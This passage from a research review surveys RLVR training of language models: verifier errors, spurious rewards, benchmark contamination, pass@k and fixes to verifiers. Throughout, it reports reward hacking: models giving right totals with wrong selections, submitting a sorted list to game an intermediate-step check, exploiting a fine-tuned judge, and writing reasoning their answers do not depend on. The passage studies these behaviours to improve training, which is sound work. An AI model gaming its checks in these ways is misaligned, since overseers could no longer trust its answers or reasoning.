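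In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) built puzzles with exactly one best selection and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding either the total or the exact selection. They then sampled 256 responses to each test puzzle and checked whether the most common total and the most common selection were right.

| Task and reward | Total correct | Selection correct |
|---|---|---|
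| Scheduling, before training | 24% | 0.4% |
| Scheduling, reward for the total | 68% | 34% |
| Scheduling, reward for the selection | 74% | 72% |
| Subsequence, reward for the total | 58% | 8% |
| Subsequence, reward for the selection | 63% | 42% |

In scheduling, rewarding the total also improved the selections, so an incomplete check doesn't always lead to a shortcut. In the subsequence task, however, the model got better at the total while its selections stayed poor. Within a few updates, it stopped writing out any reasoning and gave only a number. A small bonus for including reasoning made the responses long again but didn't fix the method. Nearly every response then contained Python code, compared with 35% before training, but the model never worked through the code to reach its answer.

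Even in the better scheduling results, the sorting that the models wrote out can't have produced the schedules. The standard method is to sort the activities by finishing time and then take each one that doesn't overlap the last one taken. The models trained on selections often opened with a list they described as sorted, but it was in the right order only about 2% of the time.

Rewarding the sort directly taught the model to submit the sorted list as its final schedule, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Models can evidently game a correct check of an intermediate step, as they can any other check. The model recovered when the reward switched to the total after 10 updates, but not when it switched after 30, even on the training puzzles.

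Alam and Rastogi also tried to show what the subsequence model was doing by fitting a statistical model that predicts its totals from simple features of the list, such as how often neighbouring values rise. The features explained 74% of the variation after training on totals and none before it. I think this would be suggestive evidence of a shortcut at most, even if the features were purely superficial, and it is weaker because some of them closely approximate the correct method.

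A model that had learned the correct method would also be predictable from them, and the models with better selections were slightly more predictable. The mismatch between totals and selections is stronger evidence.

### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

A policy can also write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures this in two ways.

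Causal importance of reasoning asks whether the model needed the text. Cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens, force the model to answer, and let pₖ be the probability it gives to the answer it eventually reached. With T tokens in all,

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1, …, T

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities agree. Suppose the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 from then on. The score, in bits, is 0.27. If it is 0.9 from the start, the score is zero, because the model had settled on its answer before writing anything.

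Sufficiency of reasoning measures whether a reader could follow the text to the answer. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning and give what remains to a second model, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. For the ribbon problem, the second model can get 1/2 from "2 − 1 1/2" with or without the question, but it needs the question to use "Subtract the second length from the first." The measure is lenient because reasoning can skip steps and still score 1.

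Qwen2.5-3B was trained with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can grade. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose on some tasks, including geometry problems where the model learned to write out slopes and line equations, but they rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. Reasoning that started out clear tended to stay clear.

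Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks, making it answer immediately, and the comparison suggests why the scores often fell. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version that wrote reasoning finished about 5 points behind the version that didn't. On the other tasks, it finished 18 points ahead. So on many of these puzzles the reasoning didn't help the model, and the reward did nothing to keep the text meaningful.

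Low causal importance therefore doesn't prove cheating, because the model may work out the answer internally by a sound method. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses early commitment to an answer as a sign of shortcuts, and the policies it trained until they exploited hints or a biased verifier did lose reasoning ability. But early commitment would also appear on any task easy enough for the model to answer at once. Low causal importance does show that a person reading the reasoning learns little about where the answer came from.

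The decline is also avoidable. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 512 examples of reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. After the usual RLVR, causal importance ended around 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy was higher. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same.

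### Hard problems that stay unlearned

If a policy occasionally gets a hard problem right, RLVR should reinforce the success and make it more common. Often this doesn't happen. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, looked at mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They call a problem unlearnable if the policy produced at least one correct answer to it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. The table shows the share of hard problems that fell into each group consistently over three runs. (The last row counts problems with no correct answer in at least one run.)

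| Group | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No correct answer | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

Chen and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because correct answers to these problems were too rare. They replayed old successes so that every problem had one correct rollout and seven wrong ones in each update, but the gap remained. It also remained when they loosened the clipping, removed the KL penalty, or sampled 64 rollouts per problem.

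Correct answers can come from invalid reasoning. In one problem, the task is to find the volume of a region in which no coordinate is negative, and the answer is 32. The model described the region as a square with corners at −8, computed an area of 256, and multiplied by 1/8 for no valid reason to get 32. The verifier accepted the answer because it was correct, but reinforcing that rollout teaches the policy nothing it could reuse. When GPT-5 Mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers, the scores were much lower on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the gap widened during training.

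The gradients are consistent with this account. Updates from correct answers to easy problems pointed in similar directions, so learning one helped with the others, while updates from unlearnable problems had little in common with each other or with any other updates. Chen and colleagues infer that the model represents the unlearnable problems badly. They had GPT-5 write similar problems and simpler subproblems, and the policy learned the subproblems well without getting much better at the originals. The evidence comes from models of at most 3 billion parameters. It is correlational, so it doesn't show whether bad reasoning causes the failure.

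"Unlearnable" also means unlearnable within a given training run. Chen and colleagues note that performance on some of these problems suddenly improved with longer training, just as performance on other problems dropped. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on problems the model could already solve. Concentrating on hard problems let the model solve more of them, but after long enough it began to lose the ability to solve easy ones.

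### Why difficulty favours shortcuts, and what works against it

Harder rules take more effort to find, but writing a list of trains takes the same effort however hard the underlying rule is. As problems get harder, genuine solutions become rarer, while many shortcuts keep working about as well as before.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, offer a model that makes this precise, though they use it to argue the opposite case. Let p be the probability that the policy reasons correctly, α the probability that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and β the probability that incorrect reasoning does. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting it leaves

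correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β)

As long as α is greater than β, correct reasoning gets a positive advantage on average and incorrect reasoning gets a negative one. Training then makes correct reasoning more likely, even though the verifier does not check the reasoning.

Suppose correct reasoning produces a correct answer with probability α = 0.9, and incorrect reasoning does so with probability β = 0.05. If the policy reasons correctly 80% of the time, about 99% of its correct answers come from correct reasoning. If it reasons correctly only 1% of the time, that share falls to 15%. Correct reasoning still earns more reward on average in the second case, but 85% of groups of sixteen rollouts will contain no correct reasoning, so any reward in those groups goes to incorrect reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

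The model also uses a single success rate, β, for all incorrect reasoning, but a particular shortcut may succeed far more often. Listing the trains passes the label check every time, while honest attempts to find a rule sometimes fail, so the inequality is reversed for that strategy and the reward favours the list. Guessing the answer to a competition problem has no such advantage. This difference may largely explain why the train puzzles and mathematics training give such different impressions of RLVR. Tasks with easily guessed answers fall in between. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) makes this point about multiple-choice training, where adding wrong options lowers the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the right one.

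As expected, recent large models skip the intended reasoning more often on harder problems, at least in evaluations. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of judging models to flag solutions that replaced an essential step with guessing, searching or a half-remembered formula. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Among answers marked correct, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much weaker GPT-4.1. Difficulty doesn't fully explain these rates, because the rate was only 16% on one hard physics benchmark whose answers are formulas.

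These figures depend on what counts as the intended method, which is contestable. In one flagged solution, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. This is a search, but it also proves the answer, because a number has only one prime factorisation. The panel disagreed with human experts about a quarter of the time. Ren and colleagues studied finished models, so their results cannot show how much of the behaviour came from RLVR.

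Wen and colleagues have the best evidence that RLVR can improve reasoning in practice. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems, and counted an attempt as successful only if a judging model accepted both the answer and the reasoning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the RLVR-trained model stayed clearly ahead even with 1,024 attempts per problem, although the original model caught up when only answers counted. The two models differed little on easier benchmarks, and not at all on a benchmark made up largely of physics problems.

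The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model, and a policy might learn to write flawed reasoning that such a judge accepts. In a second test that used no judge, Wen and colleagues trained fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate reasoning from different stages of the RLVR run. Copies trained on reasoning from later stages did better on AIME, and those trained on the final model's reasoning roughly matched its single-attempt accuracy. Reasoning that merely looked convincing would be unlikely to have that effect.

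Their own training run also shows where the improvement stops. After 400 steps, the policy nearly always answered most of the training questions correctly, but for the median question the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct answers. By then nearly every rollout for those questions earned the same reward, so the advantages were zero and a reward for answers alone could not correct the remaining flawed reasoning.

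## When higher scores do not show new reasoning ability

Benchmark accuracy can rise after RLVR even when the reward is random, though such a rise is normally treated as evidence that the reward taught the model something. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned each reward by coin flip. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding any response that put an answer in a box raised it by 13.8.

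Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The effect was also smaller on newer problems. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the training data of every model in the study, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The low starting score accounts for part of the gain. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", it scored 64.4%, which recovered 15.0 of the 21.4 points without any training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, also lowers the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned the model to the score it had without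 the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

### How a random reward can move a model

Random rewards still produce updates, because GRPO treats a response rewarded at random exactly like one rewarded by a verifier. Over many random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a response's probability cancel out on average. Correct answers do not benefit from being common, because if most of the rewarded responses are correct, so are most of the penalised ones. Training can therefore improve the model only if the random pushes happen to add up in a useful direction, or if some part of the algorithm favours one.

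Shao and colleagues suspect that the clipping in GRPO is the cause. The algorithm often takes several gradient steps on the same rollouts, with clipping limits set at, for example, 20% above and below each token's old probability. Between these limits, random pushes up and down cancel. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, positive advantages no longer raise it, but negative ones still lower it. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only positive advantages still change it.

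Clipping affects likely and less likely tokens differently because probabilities cannot exceed 1. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with an old probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping can only pull its probability up. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can reach both. Clipping therefore favours tokens the model was already very likely to write.

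Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

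Writing code would not help every model. An instruction-tuned OLMo2-7B already wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, but it was right in 21.0% of those answers, compared with 40.0% of its answers without code. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded arithmetic policies for the word "python", the policies collapsed, although the same reward improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

The evidence that clipping causes the gains from random rewards is mixed. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps, though some runs improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derived an upper bound on the effect of clipping and concluded that it is too small to act as a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's output more predictable, which does not by itself make it more accurate.

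### Memorised benchmarks or stronger models

Wu and colleagues tested whether Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remainder exactly for 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the partial text. On LiveMathBench, released in May 2025, it completed no problems exactly and answered 2.0% correctly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems and their answers were in Qwen's training data.

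To test whether random rewards would work without that advantage, they generated arithmetic expressions of 5 or 10 steps and trained on 700 of each. Exact matches were too rare to train on, so their correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these gains largely disappeared on the 10-step ones.

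Contamination and clipping can work together, because memorised answers are already likely and clipping favours likely answers. Wu and colleagues describe the gains this way. But their clean test is less decisive than they suggest, because it uses long decimal expressions, which differ from MATH-500 problems in much more than novelty. A habit that helps with word problems might not help with these expressions.

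The third explanation is model strength. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that training with a random reward harms a more accurate model less because the model produces fewer wrong answers to reinforce. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models, although QwQ comes from the Qwen team and is not an independent test. Reduced harm better explains why a strong model doesn't get worse than why it improves substantially.

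*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three explanations on two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, early in mid-training, when developers switch to selected, more task-focused data. Both were trained on the same rollouts and random rewards, 16 times for each set of rollouts. The test problems were newly generated grade-school arithmetic.

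| Checkpoint that wrote the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

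The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward cannot fully explain the gains. The difference is convincing only in the lower half of the table. In the second row, one run rose 66.5 points, and the other fifteen must have gained about 0.4 points on average.

Memorised answers cannot explain gains on new problems, though familiarity with that type of problem could. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, a mid-training checkpoint's accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but without the instruction it never exceeded 23%. The model had no maths problem to solve in either case, so the successful runs must have strengthened something more general, such as a way of setting out an answer.

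Chance plays a large part in these results. In the main experiment with ordinary rollouts, random rewards gave the early mid-training checkpoint a mean gain of 26.8 points, but only four of eight runs did well. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at just three. Picking the best run also requires checking its answers, which brings back the information about correctness that the random reward left out.

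The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that random rewards could improve a model within a narrow domain where it already tended to answer correctly. On a broad mix of prompts, random rewards made the model's output more random and reduced its abilities. The narrow sets had 100 prompts and the broad ones had 10,000, so they differed in size as well as breadth.

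Gupta and Joshi call the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Contamination very probably inflated the original MATH-500 result, plausibly through clipping. Neither contamination nor clipping explains the gains on newly generated problems, which seem to depend on what the starting model can already almost do.

### Tracing memorised answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked in the layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B for a mechanism that would explain why the model needed training to produce the answers if it had already memorised them. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. As the model trained on wrong answer keys, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text of problem and answer rose. In Llama, both rose.

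Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, to find out which restored the newly correct answers. Copying from the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research links to stored facts, worked better than copying from the attention blocks. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The researchers infer that layers 18–20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to that signal.

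Resetting the feed-forward weights in layers 18–20 to their original values cut accuracy from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 problems classed as leaked. On LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70% regardless of which weights were reset. However, the original model already scored 78% on the leaked problems, even though they were chosen because it had got them wrong. Many of the initial failures may therefore have come from the prompt or the sampling.

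Yan and colleagues could also steer the behaviour without retraining. Scaling down ten selected neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy on contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and scaling them up raised it by 4.4. The same procedure had no consistent effect on the clean benchmark. This makes it less likely that the accuracy changes arose without memorisation, simply because the selection favoured neurons that promote the correct answer's tokens.

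For a more selective test, they used a detector that weakened the circuit only when a prompt looked memorised. It activated on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, and 19 of the 128 became wrong again. It never activated on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The circuit therefore appears to be real, but weakening it in this way reversed only 15% of the new successes. The rest may rely on memory stored elsewhere, better formatting, or ordinary reasoning.

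### New ability or more reliable answers

Even with correct rewards and clean problems, a higher score has two possible meanings. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may solve the same problems more reliably. Pass@k helps to separate these by giving a model several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

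1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 26%. With 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both, so its average pass@256 is about 99.7%. After training, it solves the first problem in 95% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen to 47.5%, while pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama models. The RLVR-trained versions scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

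With that many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck may matter more on harder problems, as in the AIME comparison by Wen and colleagues, where the base model caught up with the trained model only when the grading counted final answers and ignored the reasoning.

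Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a different objection. They argue that most RLVR updates go to problems where pass@256 has no room to rise. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ is indistinguishable from 1. More training on that problem can raise pass@1, but its side effects can make other problems unsolvable. (One success in eight is a rough estimate. A problem with a true success rate of 1% will sometimes produce it too, and its pass@256 is only 92%.)

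Their training runs fit this account. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell despite these gains.

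Some of that movement between solved and unsolved would occur without any training. A problem with a success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of going unsolved in one set of 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved in the next. In a second, more persuasive experiment, Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no correct rollout, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, but their formulation scores a wrong answer −1, so an update can shift probability from that answer to others.

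The limit may also come from sparse verdicts rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for writing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already wrote it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never did. A reward that rose as the text got closer to the quotation could teach even models that almost never wrote it. Few real tasks have such a reward, because measuring the distance to a solution usually requires knowing the solution.

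Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 through 13 RLVR checkpoints. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, with no sign of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had reported in larger models. Pass@256 was measured on 128 problems, so its rise represents about three more problems solved.

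Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic errors in the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activations. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another classifier, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but little better than chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that RLVR changed which answers the model gives but not how it represents reasoning errors. However, the model improved by only 3.3 points, which leaves little opportunity to observe deeper change, and detecting a planted error is only a small part of reasoning.

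### Fewer ways of reasoning

Pass@k can fall because a model stops trying different approaches. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of diversity in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and, at several points during training, sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training prompts. The responses became steadily more alike in wording, logic and meaning. This happened with both GRPO and DAPO, a variant with looser upper clipping that is meant to encourage exploration.

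Zhang, Yue and colleagues grouped responses that shared the same algebraic steps and found that most prompts ended up with two to four recurring solution structures. The narrowing was stronger on prompts from the training set, 44.9% of which had at most two structures, compared with 22.4% of unseen prompts. Having fewer structures is harmless, and even useful, if the remaining ones are sound, but it lowers accuracy when they all fail on a problem that an abandoned approach would have solved.

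### Controls for claims about reasoning

The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a random or otherwise uninformative reward as a standard control. The control run should use the same model, prompts and number of steps, and the evaluation should use the best prompt for the untrained model. In the original experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. This difference only roughly estimates what the correct reward contributed, because the two rewards can improve a model in different ways. With correct rewards, for example, the model's use of code first rose, then declined as it got better at reasoning in words. Random rewards can also give very different results across seeds, so one control run is not enough.

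Testing several model families guards against behavior peculiar to one of them. Testing several versions of Qwen is not enough, because Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Benchmarks should also be newer than all of a model's training data, including the RLVR problems, which many developers do not publish. Training on a problem with RLVR tends to make a model's responses to it more alike, which allows a partial check. Zhang, Yue and colleagues sample many responses to a problem and measure how similar the closest ones are. Given one problem from the RLVR training set and one from outside it, this method identifies the training problem about 70% of the time. That is accurate enough to help audit a whole benchmark, but too unreliable to show whether a model trained on a particular problem.

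New competitions avoid this issue but are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and most of the 4.5-point gain from an uninformative reward could come from one problem. Generated problems are unlimited, but they usually test only one narrow skill.

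## Which repairs to verifier signals have worked in training

Developers can respond to a verifier's mistakes by adjusting the training update to allow for them, correcting the answer keys and tests, improving the verifier, occasionally using a more reliable check, or looking for exploitation directly. Each approach has helped in some cases, usually against the one kind of error it was designed for. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. They found no method that had handled random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

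### Correcting the update for known error rates

A formula can undo the average effect of a verifier's errors if the errors are random and their rates are known. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such corrections. The earlier checker, which accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, has a Youden's J of 0.7.

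The backward correction replaces the verdict r with

r̂ = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

where a is the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. An acceptance becomes 0.9/0.7 = +1.29 and a rejection becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, just as they would under a perfect verifier. The drawback is extra noise. The two possible rewards are 1/J apart, so with a poor verifier whose J is 0.1, a single mistaken verdict moves the reward by 10.

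The forward correction needs only b and aims only to point the average update in the right direction. It can do this by giving an acceptance a weight of b and a rejection a weight of b − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A correct answer then gets 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 on average, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rules rejected, about 10% of them according to Gupta and Joshi.

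GRPO's normalisation would cancel both corrections, because each one only rescales and shifts the verdicts. The only accepted answer in a group of four gets an advantage of +1.73 whether its acceptance counts as 1 or as 1.29. Cai and colleagues therefore correct after normalising. El Mansouri and colleagues, who also use the backward correction, either skip dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, or divide by an estimate of what it would have been with perfect verdicts.

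In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, the checker rejected correct answers written in certain formats. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested their version with existing reward models, whose error rates they estimated on a labelled fifth of the GSM8K training problems. Under Dr. GRPO, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 52.5% to 59.2% with one reward model, and raised Qwen3-0.6B's score by 2.3 points with each of two reward models. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

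Some of these gains may be due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with corrected rewards and the usual division by the standard deviation. By their algebra, this combination leaves the update unchanged, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. They interpreted the fall as evidence that the correction needs an adjusted divisor. A simpler explanation is that equivalent runs can differ by 3.7 points, which is more than the 2.7 and 2.8 points gained with the full correction.

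Under Dr. GRPO, the backward correction also amounts to multiplying every advantage by 1/J. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe the correction used by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. The multiplication also weakens any KL penalty relative to the reward. This could explain why, in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-1B scored higher with artificial errors and the correction (71.0%) than with perfect verdicts (65.7%). Training on uncorrected verdicts with larger steps and a weaker penalty would show how much the correction itself contributes.

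Forward correction fails when the errors in the answer keys match the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang trained on data in which half of the answer keys contained wrong answers that a model had produced, and gave the correction the true error rates. Neither forward correction nor four other modified algorithms consistently improved on plain GRPO, and all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct keys. On BIRD, a database-query dataset with human errors, runs with forward correction finished 5.1 to 16.3 points below runs on clean data, and the correction made one model's results worse.

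The J analysis predicts this failure, because J is negative on questions whose answer key contains the policy's most common wrong answer and close to 1 on the others. Correcting with a single pair of error rates for the whole dataset changes the size of every update but cannot reverse only the updates on questions where J is negative.

### Correcting the keys and tests

The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found for wrong answer keys was to recheck the labels, which takes skilled work. For each of the 600 BIRD examples, one member of Zhu and Kang's team proposed a correction, a second person verified it, and a third settled disagreements.

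Developers can concentrate repairs on the test suites that produce the most false rewards. In Zhang's study of leaky programming tests, 16 samples per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those false rewards. The repairs would probably have helped the policy only slightly, because Zhang's stricter tests hardly changed held-out accuracy.

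Rajan's automatic loop, which ran each candidate test before accepting it, fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for only $3.60. In another study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, hardening the graders for tool-using agents cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. Researchers have mostly tested such repairs on finished models, so it is unclear how a policy would respond to them over a long training run.

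### Rechecking rejected answers

Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so a second check of the answers they reject can recover most of the correct answers they miss. Xu and colleagues built TinyV for this second check by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong. It takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer as input, and outputs "True" or "False". Because it runs only after a rejection and writes no reasoning, it added just 6% overhead to training.

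Xu and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on 5,000 problems that had produced false negatives. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
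| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

Most of the gain from TinyV was on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues selected because their answers are hard for rules to check. TinyV made little difference on the other three benchmarks, where the average gain was 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. The 1.6-point gain amounts to about four more AMC problems solved.

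Language-model graders help by providing a training signal on prompts where a rule-based checker rejects every correct answer. In one comparison from early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct rollout for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% for language-model graders. In the 15% of prompts that make up the difference, at least one rollout was correct, but the rule-based checker gave every rollout a reward of zero.

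TinyV can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse, so it cannot remove the rules' false positives and may add its own. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how often it adds them.

The hybrid verifier that Huang and colleagues built from Math-Verify and an off-the-shelf judge works in the same way. Training with it gained 2.3 points over rules alone but took 25.7% longer, and when the judge was fine-tuned, the policy learned to exploit it. xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify in offline tests, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

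Gains in training are probably this small because policies adapt to a checker's false negatives. If a checker accepts only boxed answers, the policy soon learns to box its answers, and a verifier that accepts other formats has few mistakes left to correct. An offline test still counts every correct answer that only the better verifier accepts, including many in formats that a trained policy no longer uses.

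A less reliable model can still be useful if its role is limited. Agrawal, Liu and Huang's policy collapsed when a process reward model supplied the reward. They also tried consulting that kind of model only when the verifier had rejected every rollout in a group, so that it could never rank a wrong answer above an accepted one. Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided the hacking. Other loopholes need a check designed for them, like the renaming test that Helff and colleagues used to stop a policy from listing trains.

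### Training a judge to resist known triggers

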